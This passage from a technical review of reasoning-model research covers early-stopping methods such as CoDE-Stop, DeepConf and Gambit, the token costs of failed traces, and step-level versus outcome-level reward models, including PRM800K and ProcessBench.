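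Subhnil and colleagues' main probe predicted right answers with an AUC of 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 from features of the text. For the 8B model, it gave at least an even chance of being right to 81% of the traces that had become unrecoverable, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that remained recoverable. A second probe, trained differently on the same internal activity, ranked the recoverable traces higher. The model's apparently greater confidence after a fatal error therefore depends partly on the probe's design.

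Finding the fatal step was even harder, and no single probe beat a rule that always placed it the same fraction of the way through the trace. Subhnil and colleagues estimated each chance of success from only 4 to 16 rollouts, and they suspect that the resulting labels partly explain the poor performance. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports 89.4% accuracy for a probe on a different task, identifying traces that carried a planted error forward. If most traces did not carry the error forward, a classifier could score well on that task by nearly always answering "no".

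## How much computation failed solutions use and what stopping early saves

Reasoning models usually write more when they fail. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that Qwen3-4B's correct traces on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens and its wrong ones more than 25,000. Because 31% of the traces were wrong, they used nearly half of all the tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, found that wrong traces were longer in all 12 combinations of model and test they examined, but the size of the gap varied widely. The table gives median lengths in words for six of them.

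| Test | Model | Right traces | Wrong traces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 5,752 | 14,898 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2024 | Phi-4-reasoning | 1,823 | 11,555 | 6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3.5-9B | 9,432 | 26,563 | 2.8 |
| GPQA | Qwen3-8B | 2,220 | 3,468 | 1.6 |
| GPQA | Phi-4-reasoning | 1,475 | 5,622 | 3.8 |
| GPQA | Qwen3.5-9B | 3,296 | 5,249 | 1.6 |

Part of this gap arises because hard problems take longer and models fail them more often, not because errors persist. Suppose a model always writes 5,000 tokens on an easy problem, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 30,000 on a hard one, which it gets right 20% of the time. With equal numbers of attempts at each, its wrong traces would average about 27,200 tokens and its right ones about 9,500, even though right and wrong traces for the same problem are equally long.

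Comparing traces for the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to generate 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems. When a right and a wrong trace for the same problem were compared, the right one was shorter about 72% of the time on MATH-500 and 64% of the time on school word problems, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Length can also cause failure. On MATH-500, 17.7% of traces reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before giving an answer, and Mallappa left these out of the comparison.

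The tokens after a fatal error look wasted only in hindsight, since a program that stops a trace has to predict the failure.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, of which 600 succeed after 10,000 tokens each and 400 fail after 30,000 each. The failures then use 12 million of the 18 million tokens. A detector checks every trace at token 5,000 and stops 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes. The 300 stopped traces use 1.5 million tokens, the 540 remaining successes use 5.4 million and the 160 remaining failures use 4.8 million. These numbers and the variations in the table are invented.

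| Rule | Right answers | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 600 | 18.0 | 30,000 |
| Detector as described | 540 | 11.7 | 21,700 |
| Each check costs 1,000 tokens | 540 | 12.7 | 23,500 |
| Detector stops 30% of successes | 420 | 11.1 | 26,400 |
| Stop every trace at 10,000 tokens | 600 | 10.0 | 16,700 |

The detector no longer reduces the number of tokens used per right answer if each check uses 4,500 tokens, or if checks use none but the detector halts 40% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Each false alarm saves 5,000 tokens but loses a right answer.

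The length limit does best here only because every success ends at exactly 10,000 tokens. In practice, the lengths of successful and failed traces overlap, and a limit of 8,000 words would cut off more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's correct traces on AIME 2024. Even so, a detector is worth running only if it can beat a well-chosen length limit.

The detector saves 6.3 million tokens, enough for about 540 more traces under the same rule. If these succeeded as often as the first 1,000, they would add about 290 correct answers, but retrying problems that the model can't solve would add none. The same trade-off applies to agents. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping runs that the model predicted would fail saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

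### Settled answers and failing traces

A program can stop a trace because its answer has settled or because the trace seems to be failing. If the answer has settled, the program can use it immediately and skip the remaining checks. The main risk is that the answer is wrong and the model would have corrected it. Caldarella and colleagues lost accuracy this way when they stopped traces at stable answers. If the trace is failing, it has no answer worth using, so the program has to leave it out of a vote, start again or report that it has no solution.

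*Settle* (2026) trains a model to end its reasoning once its answer stops changing. Accuracy was 7.0 points higher than with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the model used 6.8% fewer tokens.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied whether models give up when they should, using puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Five models almost never gave up unprompted, even when they failed most of the puzzles. With a prompt that encouraged it to give up, Qwen3-32B did so on only about 30% of the hardest puzzles that it usually failed, and on about 10% of those it usually solved. When it attempted puzzles beyond its ability and got them wrong, it used two to three times as many tokens as when it gave up.

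Guan and colleagues then trained smaller models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B's rate of futile attempts fell from 65.5% to 7.0%. This reward also trains the model to give up on problems it would solve 40% of the time, because attempting them earns less than 0 on average.

### CoDE-Stop

Hosseini and colleagues' method, CoDE-Stop (confidence dynamics early stop), has one rule for settled answers and another for failing traces. Each time the model writes "Wait", a program asks for a trial answer and records its confidence c, the average probability of the tokens in that answer. The reasoning then continues from where it was, unless one of these conditions holds:

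- **Settled answer:** c reaches a threshold, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two checks.
- **Failing trace:** the weighted total of unstable checks reaches a limit. Check i is unstable if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55.

A fall in confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 counts as unstable because 2 × 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.50, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 does not. The weight of an unstable check is ln(T/Tᵢ) + 1, where Tᵢ is the token at which it happened and T is the current token. At token 10,000, an unstable check from token 1,000 has a weight of 3.3 and a new one has a weight of 1. Early checks get more weight because confidence separated right traces from wrong ones best near the start, and later rose in wrong traces too.

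The table compares CoDE-Stop with DEER, an earlier method that stops only when confidence is high. Accuracy is an average over four tests, and the token counts include trial answers.

| Model | Full reasoning: accuracy (%) | Tokens | DEER: accuracy (%) | Tokens | CoDE-Stop: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4 | 8,344 | 77.4 | 6,294 | 76.9 | 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 7,532 | 79.6 | 4,684 | 78.1 | 4,287 |
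| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 66.0 | 7,514 | 64.2 | 6,292 | 63.3 | 5,848 |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2 | 5,729 | 72.0 | 4,830 | 71.3 | 4,622 |

CoDE-Stop saved 19% to 43% of the tokens and lost 1.5 to 5.2 points of accuracy. Most of the saving seems to come from stopping at settled answers, since DEER does only that and CoDE-Stop used 4% to 8% fewer tokens than DEER. The methods used different numbers of tokens, so the table does not show which would be more accurate with equal computation.

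The rule for failing traces also partly measures length, because the weighted total grows with trace length. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to remove this growth, the savings almost disappeared. Length was not the whole signal, however, because at matched accuracy CoDE-Stop shortened wrong traces more than DEER with a 40-step limit did.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) independently tested ten stopping methods on the same stored traces, counting the tokens each method used for its checks, and found much less favorable results. In mathematics and science, CoDE-Stop lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 82.4% to 60.1%, while DEER lowered it to 77.3%. In coding, CoDE-Stop lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 53.0% to 36.4%, barely above the 35.6% the model scored without reasoning. The difference between the two studies may be partly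 due to their settings, since Hosseini and colleagues adjusted the limit for failing traces to each model and test, while Nguyen and colleagues used the defaults.

No method in the audit was best for every model. Using the correct answers to choose the shortest successful reasoning length for each question would have given GPT-OSS-20B an accuracy of 89.4%, so better stopping could in principle raise accuracy as well as save tokens. Some models kept reasoning in the final answer after the program ended their reasoning phase, which reduced the number of tokens saved.

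### DeepConf

DeepConf is a method for majority voting that stops weak traces before they vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define confidence at each token from the probabilities pⱼ of the k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ

If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and C is high. For each question, the method then works as follows:

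1. The model writes 16 complete traces.
2. A program averages C over every window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average.
3. The program sets a threshold from these scores. In the strict version only the top 10% of the 16 traces pass, and in the lenient version 90% pass.
4. The model writes further traces, and the program stops any trace whose current average falls below the threshold.
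5. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the confidence-weighted vote or the number of traces reaches 512.

Across three models and four mathematics contests, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting over 512 full traces. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 97.1% to 97.9% with 84.7% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell in 3 of the 12 cases, by less than one percentage point in each. However, these results do not show how much of the savings came from stopping weak traces, because the final step also saves tokens on easy questions without stopping any trace early, and the majority-voting baseline had no such step.

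Mallappa compared methods at equal token use. On MATH-500, with half the tokens of 16 full traces, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best early-stopping rule gave 88.4%. With 70% of the tokens, sampling fewer traces gave 90.8% and a 2,048-token confidence window gave 88.7%. On school word problems, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, too small a difference to interpret.

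The confidence score mostly measured trace length. A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest average tends to be lower even if its reasoning is no worse. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score's AUC was 0.49 on MATH-500 and 0.52 on the word problems, about the same as guessing. But the study used one small model and fairly easy problems, and many traces were shorter than a single window. DeepConf may do better with the larger models and harder contests that Fu and colleagues tested.

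### Bursts of backtracking

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tried to distinguish useful self-correction from repeated indecision. They used a language model to score how strongly each line of a trace retracts or reconsiders earlier work. Lines above a chosen score count as backtracks, and consecutive backtracks that start within 500 words of each other form a burst. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's wrong traces averaged about 4.7 bursts of two or more backtracks, and its correct traces about 1.8. The first backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces, so an early correction is not a sign of failure.

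The exit rule uses only the text written so far. At a set depth, such as 2,000 words, it estimates the probability of failure from the number, timing and clustering of backtracks, and it stops the trace if that probability is too high. At 2,000 words, it does not stop traces with fewer than two backtracks.

At that depth, the burst rule removed 21.7% of AIME 2024 traces and 27.0% of AIME 2025 traces. The remaining traces were 73.5% and 64.5% accurate, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% for all traces, so the rule did little better than removing traces at random. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi emphasize its large advantage over discarding every trace longer than 2,000 words, which scored 10.0% and 6.7%. Those scores are exactly 3 and 2 questions out of 30, which suggests that a question counted as wrong if all its traces were discarded. The burst rule avoids leaving questions without traces mainly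 because it lets most traces run to their full length.

At 12,000 words, the simple length limit did slightly better (80.6% and 71.7%) than the burst rule (79.4% and 69.3%). The results also leave out the computation a model uses to score every line.

### Moving computation to better beginnings

The other option is to spend the saved tokens on more promising traces. Liao and colleagues did this once, after the first 512 tokens, and Chen and colleagues' TAAR restarts a trace from a point before a suspected trap. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, do it repeatedly with a program called Gambit. It starts 256 traces for a question, and a small neural network scores each step from the model's internal activity. Every 200 tokens, Gambit stops the 16 traces with the lowest average scores and replaces them with new continuations of the 16 highest-scoring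 prefixes. It then chooses the answer by a vote across the finished traces, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

On one hard AIME problem, fresh attempts succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for continuations from the highest-scoring prefix. A high-scoring prefix can still contain an error, which then carries over into every continuation. The AIME problem is a selected example, and the table gives more representative results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with tokens in millions per question. STEP uses the same scoring network as Gambit but only removes traces.

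| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens | HMMT 2024 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 256 traces | 86.7 | 6.02 | 50.8 | 7.62 |
| DeepConf | 90.0 | 3.27 | 58.3 | 4.28 |
| STEP | 86.7 | 3.96 | 61.7 | 4.02 |
| Gambit | 90.0 | 3.07 | 65.0 | 3.00 |

Yang and colleagues gave every method the same hardware and a limit of 256 complete traces, but not the same number of tokens. In this table, Gambit was at least as accurate as the other methods while using fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain its lead. The comparison is less clear for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2025, where Gambit scored 85.8% to STEP's 83.3% but used 13% more tokens. That 2.5-point lead is smaller than the 3.3 points that one question is worth on a 30-question contest.

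Gambit also waits until a trace has 12,000 tokens before using it as a source of new continuations, because early scores are unreliable. That is as long as Qwen3-4B's average correct trace in Hosseini and colleagues' experiment. Gambit's results are therefore weak evidence on whether a program can catch an error near the start.

### Underthinking

Stopping early makes sense if models persist too long with bad reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that models also abandon good reasoning too soon, a problem they call underthinking. In the reasoning models they tested, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418% more often. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that, according to a judge model, could have led to the right answer.

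The 70% figure is weak evidence because the judging method wrongly accepted about 18% of incorrect approaches in a check. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, a response with six incorrect approaches would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that the method accepted.

However, some models do abandon right answers, as Caldarella and colleagues found. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had reached the right solution in 26% of its failures on MATH-500. After aggressive compression to 3-bit numbers, the share rose to 52%. Making 50 words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely shortened traces by 12% to 23% on average, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved.

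But changing approach is often the right decision. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles, where a program can check whether a line of reasoning could still reach a solution. About half of the changes of approach marked by words such as "alternatively" abandoned a line that could no longer reach one. Discouraging these words would therefore also discourage useful backtracking.

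Abandoning a line of reasoning that could still succeed had little connection with wrong answers. In these traces, the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times those of other traces of the same length on the same task, compared with 2.90 times for traces that contained an invalid derivation. The main harm was wasted computation, since the detour typically used about 21% of the trace's tokens. The model usually still found the answer by another route or by returning to the abandoned line, so stopping the trace during the detour would often lose a right answer.

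## Step labels against final-answer labels: the human-labelled experiments

Li and colleagues found that an invalid derivation does more harm than a change of approach. If that is right, a useful verifier has to recognize invalid steps. The case for training verifiers on step labels goes back to two experiments that predate reasoning models, one at DeepMind in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2023. In both, people read solutions written by language models and marked where the reasoning went wrong.

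### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They recorded how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. To measure the second, people read 200 solutions with right answers from each version of the model. In one solution, about face masks, the model doubled a daily total because "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12.

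One version of the model learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the correct answer, and repeated this for several rounds. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because a person wrote every step. With majority voting, the first version got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first version's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

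Uesato and colleagues also trained an ORM on final answers and a PRM on step labels. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. This produced only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM's training from the finished ORM. In the results below, a verifier scored 96 solutions to each test problem, and the answer whose solutions had the highest total score was selected.

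| How the model learned | Verifier | Wrong final answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

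The paper emphasizes the contrast between 12.4% for training on final answers and 3.8% for its best process-based method. But only the process-based method started from human solutions, so step labels were not the only difference. A version that started from human solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7%. Replacing the ORM with the PRM alone lowered the rate from 4.4% to 3.5%, or about two solutions in 200. Imitating human solutions therefore seems to explain most of the improvement, and step labels little of it.

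These rates are also imprecise. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. Under the same two rules, the 3.8% rate would be 0.5% and 7.1%. Raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but the paper's agreement statistic implies they would have agreed on about 80% by chance.

The ORM behaved much like a PRM. Its step scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Some disagreement with the training labels is unavoidable, because they mark every step of a failed solution "incorrect", including the correct steps at the start, and no verifier can predict a mistake that the model hasn't made yet. But the ORM also agreed more with people's labels at the last step, where the whole solution is visible. Uesato and colleagues suspect that an ORM learns to recognize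 correct steps because this is easier than working out the answer.

That helps explain the second row of the table. Flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels, when the model trained on solutions chosen by the ORM's scores instead of by the final-answer check. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

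Verifier scores also helped decide when not to answer. Declining the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores cut the error rate on answered problems from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Using a verifier during generation worked less well than using it to rank finished solutions. At each step the model wrote 96 candidates, and a program kept the one with the highest score. Final-answer error was about 1 percentage point higher with the PRM and 3 points higher with the ORM. In many of the failures, none of the 96 candidates was valid, and often they all made the same mistake. Finished solutions varied more, because small differences early on led to different continuations. These preliminary experiments suggest that a verifier can rank finished solutions well and still guide generation poorly.

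### How OpenAI collected 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model (the base version of GPT-4), far more labels, and harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Their labellers marked a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress toward the solution. They marked all other steps as negative, so a true but unreasonable step could get a negative label. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them toward one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions.

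At first, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point. This was slow and repetitive and supplied only about 5% of the labels. After that, they worked through complete solutions in ten rounds:

1. The model wrote many solutions to each problem.
2. A program picked out those with wrong final answers.
3. The current PRM scored them, and labellers received the ones with the highest scores.
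4. Labellers judged each step and stopped at the first negative one.
5. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels so far.

A solution with a wrong answer and a high score almost certainly contains a step that the PRM has misjudged, so labelling it is more informative than labelling one with an obvious mistake. Because such solutions were selected for labelling, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. After filtering, the PRM800K dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It included 4,500 problems from MATH's test set, and the 500 left for testing became the MATH-500 benchmark that many later studies use.

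Labellers stopped at the first error, so the step labels told the model only one thing that outcome supervision didn't, the location of the first mistake. This kept the comparison between the two methods simple. It also kept the labelling effort similar, because without an answer key, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right.

### The large comparison and the controlled one

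When each method selected from 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. In one selected example, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, only 0.1% of attempts succeeded. The PRM ranked a correct one highest, whereas majority voting has almost no chance of returning an answer that rare.

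The PRM still missed some plausible errors. In one problem, two bags each hold one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The model counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, and the PRM accepted the step. There are ten ways, because Bob's bag now has two balls of the color Alice moved and he can return either one.

Lightman and colleagues also used recent AP exams, which are for advanced high-school students, and recent exams from the AMC, a mathematics contest. The model could not have seen these exams in training. For each question, they chose among 100 solutions.

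| Test | Questions | PRM (%) | ORM (%) | Majority voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM did best on every test. Its overall lead over majority voting comes to about 27 questions, 17 of them from the AMC. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams.

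None of these results isolates the effect of step labels, because the PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set contained 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem and was about ten times as large as the PRM's, which consisted mostly of wrong solutions chosen to expose the PRM's weaknesses. Training the ORM on a mixture that included the PRM's solutions did not improve it.

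A fair comparison needed more labels than people could affordably supply. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM as a substitute labeller for small models, which had about 200 times less computation in their initial training. The small verifiers learned from identical solutions and differed only in their labels:

- **Step labels:** the large PRM judged each step up to the first error.
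- **Whole-solution labels:** the large PRM accepted a solution only if it judged every step correct.
- **Final-answer labels:** a program checked the answer.

When choosing among 500 solutions, the verifiers trained on step labels did best at every size of training set. Since the same judge supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, the advantage must come from knowing where the mistake is. Whole-solution labels beat final-answer labels, probably because final-answer labels count flawed reasoning as correct when it reaches the right answer. This comparison is the best evidence in either paper that step labels themselves improve selection, though a model stood in for the human labellers.

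In the same setting, training on convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as training on random ones. Retraining the model that selected the convincing solutions, as OpenAI had done when collecting PRM800K, was unstable and brought no further gain.

Lightman and colleagues attribute DeepMind's weaker result to its small scale. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in Lightman and colleagues' controlled experiment, a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

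### Turning step scores into one score

Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, so a solution with five steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.96 would get about 0.35.

This product can be read as the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. PRM800K fits this assumption because labelling stopped at the first error, so the PRM never learned from steps after an error. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the labels mark whether all the steps so far are correct. A score trained on them already includes the chance of an earlier error, so multiplying the scores would count that chance again.

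Two alternatives are less sensitive to length: the minimum step score and the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n step scores.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.40, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Five steps at 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fifty steps at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 49 steps at 0.98, one at 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

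Multiplying the step scores gives a solution with fifty steps at 0.98 about the same score as a five-step solution with one seriously doubtful step, and a solution with 53 steps at 0.98 would score lower. Taking the minimum avoids this but ignores every step except the worst, so a solution with five doubtful steps at 0.41 ranks above one with a single doubtful step at 0.40. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it can stay high when a long solution contains one bad step.

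A penalty for length can be justified. If fifty steps each have an accurate score of 0.98, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. The penalty becomes unfair when the verifier's scores are slightly too low, because multiplying them compounds the error, or when the model corrects its mistakes.

The choice has made little difference to accuracy. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a gap of three problems. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found only marginal differences among the product, minimum, average and last step score. But *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last score works poorly for PRMs trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues found the same, but also found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on automatic labels from rollouts, where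 each score estimates the chance of eventual success.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product of step scores with their geometric mean as ways to choose among 32 solutions to a problem. With one Qwen PRM, the product chose a right answer to 372 of 500 MATH problems and the geometric mean to 369, but the two methods chose different solutions to 216 of the problems. Zheng then deleted one step from a solution and entered the shortened version as a candidate. Across seven verifiers and two benchmarks, this changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's, by an average of 9.6 percentage points, though by only 1 to 2 points for the Qwen PRM. Removing a factor below 1 raises a product, so a solution can score higher by leaving out part of its argument.

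### Short solutions and self-correction

Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the PRM only to choose among its finished solutions. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), credits the result to "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which could wrongly suggest that the model learned from those rewards. Uesato and colleagues did train a model with verifier scores, and the ORM and PRM gave almost the same results. Researchers have tested step rewards in reinforcement learning more fully since 2025.

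Neither experiment showed that checking steps saves computation. The 78.2% result required 1,860 complete solutions per problem, and even solutions with a false first step ran to the end.

The solutions were also short. Uesato and colleagues labelled solutions that averaged about six steps, and OpenAI's labellers judged about 11 steps per solution. The reasoning traces on which Chen and colleagues tested their trap predictor averaged about 56 segments. If each step has a value of 0.98, multiplying the values gives 0.89 for six steps and 0.32 for 56.

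Older models rarely corrected themselves, so labellers missed little by stopping at the first error. If they stop there with a reasoning model, they can miss a later correction. Suppose a trace treats 48 as the least common multiple, then notices the mistake and finishes with the right count of 24. If a PRM gives the false step a score of 0.2, the whole trace can score at most 0.2, whether its score is the product of the step scores or the lowest of them.

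Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured this problem in three published PRMs, using only solutions with correct final answers. The PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions without errors, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it. They also trained one PRM on PRM800K and a second on labels that count a step as correct if it repairs an earlier mistake. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the first reached 71.2% accuracy and the second 81.6%. Some of that gap may come from scoring solutions by their last step, which suits human-labelled PRMs poorly. The second PRM also had a different and larger training set.

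The advantage of step labels may not extend far beyond mathematics either. Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on PRM800K and confirmed that a PRM beat a comparable ORM on mathematics. The two performed about equally across 14 academic subjects, although a language model had labelled the steps for that comparison.

Even within mathematics, human labels don't guarantee a good verifier. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels did worse than majority voting. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, a flaw that Uesato and colleagues had hoped step feedback would remove. The PRM identified the error in 50% of such solutions to MATH problems and in about 30% of those to olympiad-level problems.

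## Step verifiers without human labels and how well they find errors

Human step labels are slow and expensive to collect, so most researchers now generate them automatically. The most common methods start from problems with known final answers, so a program can check a model's answer with very little compute.

### Labels from rollouts

In Monte Carlo labelling, a step counts as correct if enough rollouts from it reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used 2024 method, tests every step this way, so a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 128 rollouts. OmegaPRM, from the same year, needs fewer because it uses a binary search, which Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. For a failed 16-step solution, the program first tests step 8. If any rollout succeeds, it places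 the first error later and tests step 12. If all fail, it tests step 4. Four tests are enough to choose a location for the first error.

These rollouts measure prefix value, the chance of reaching the right answer from the steps so far, rather than whether a step is correct. Suppose a model wrongly treats 48 as the least common multiple but still reaches the right answer in 20% of its continuations. If one successful rollout is enough to label the step "correct", a single success sends the binary search past the error. The chance of at least one success in eight rollouts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and with 32 rollouts it rises to 99.9%.

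On hard problems, the labels can also mark correct steps as incorrect. If a model reaches the answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, and the step gets the label "incorrect". A stricter threshold passes fewer incorrect steps but rejects more correct ones. Requiring four successes out of eight would pass the 48 step only 6% of the time, but it would also reject 59% of correct steps from which the model succeeds 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven successes, and the verifiers got worse as the threshold rose.

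*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with human labels. The rollout labels placed the first error too early mainly on problems the model seldom solved. With a strong Qwen model, they placed it too late mainly on problems the model usually solved, because it kept correcting the mistake.

This affects the claim that errors arise early. Sun and colleagues report that, in 22,000 failed solutions, the first error came earlier on harder problems. They may have located these errors with rollouts, as they did for their training data. Rollouts on hard problems also fail from correct prefixes, so this method would produce some of that pattern even if the real errors were evenly spread.

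### ProcessBench

To test these verifiers, researchers need solutions in which people have located the errors. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from four sources, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step or accepted the whole solution. At least three experts, out of at most five, had to agree on each label, and about 30% of the solutions were excluded because the experts could not agree.

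A verifier gets two accuracies. One, a, is the share of flawed solutions in which it picks exactly the right step, and the other, b, is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. Its F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

A verifier that accepts every solution gets an F1 of zero. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data did little better on Omni-MATH, with an F1 of 7.7. It accepted 95% of the flawless solutions but located only 4% of the errors.

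The experts also found wrong steps in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to GSM8K problems, and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The models that wrote these solutions were from 2024, and most were small. Still, a rollout that reaches the right answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning on a hard problem than on an easy one.

### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of labels. The judge in the third row is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that labeled each step of the solutions used in the second row. The scores are F1 on ProcessBench.

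| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Training on rollout labels worked best for school problems and worst for olympiad ones, as one would expect if the labels mostly reflect what the labelling model can solve. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels located 12% of the errors and rejected 46% of the flawless solutions. The PRM trained on human labels located 30% and rejected 14%, although its training problems came only from the easier MATH collection.

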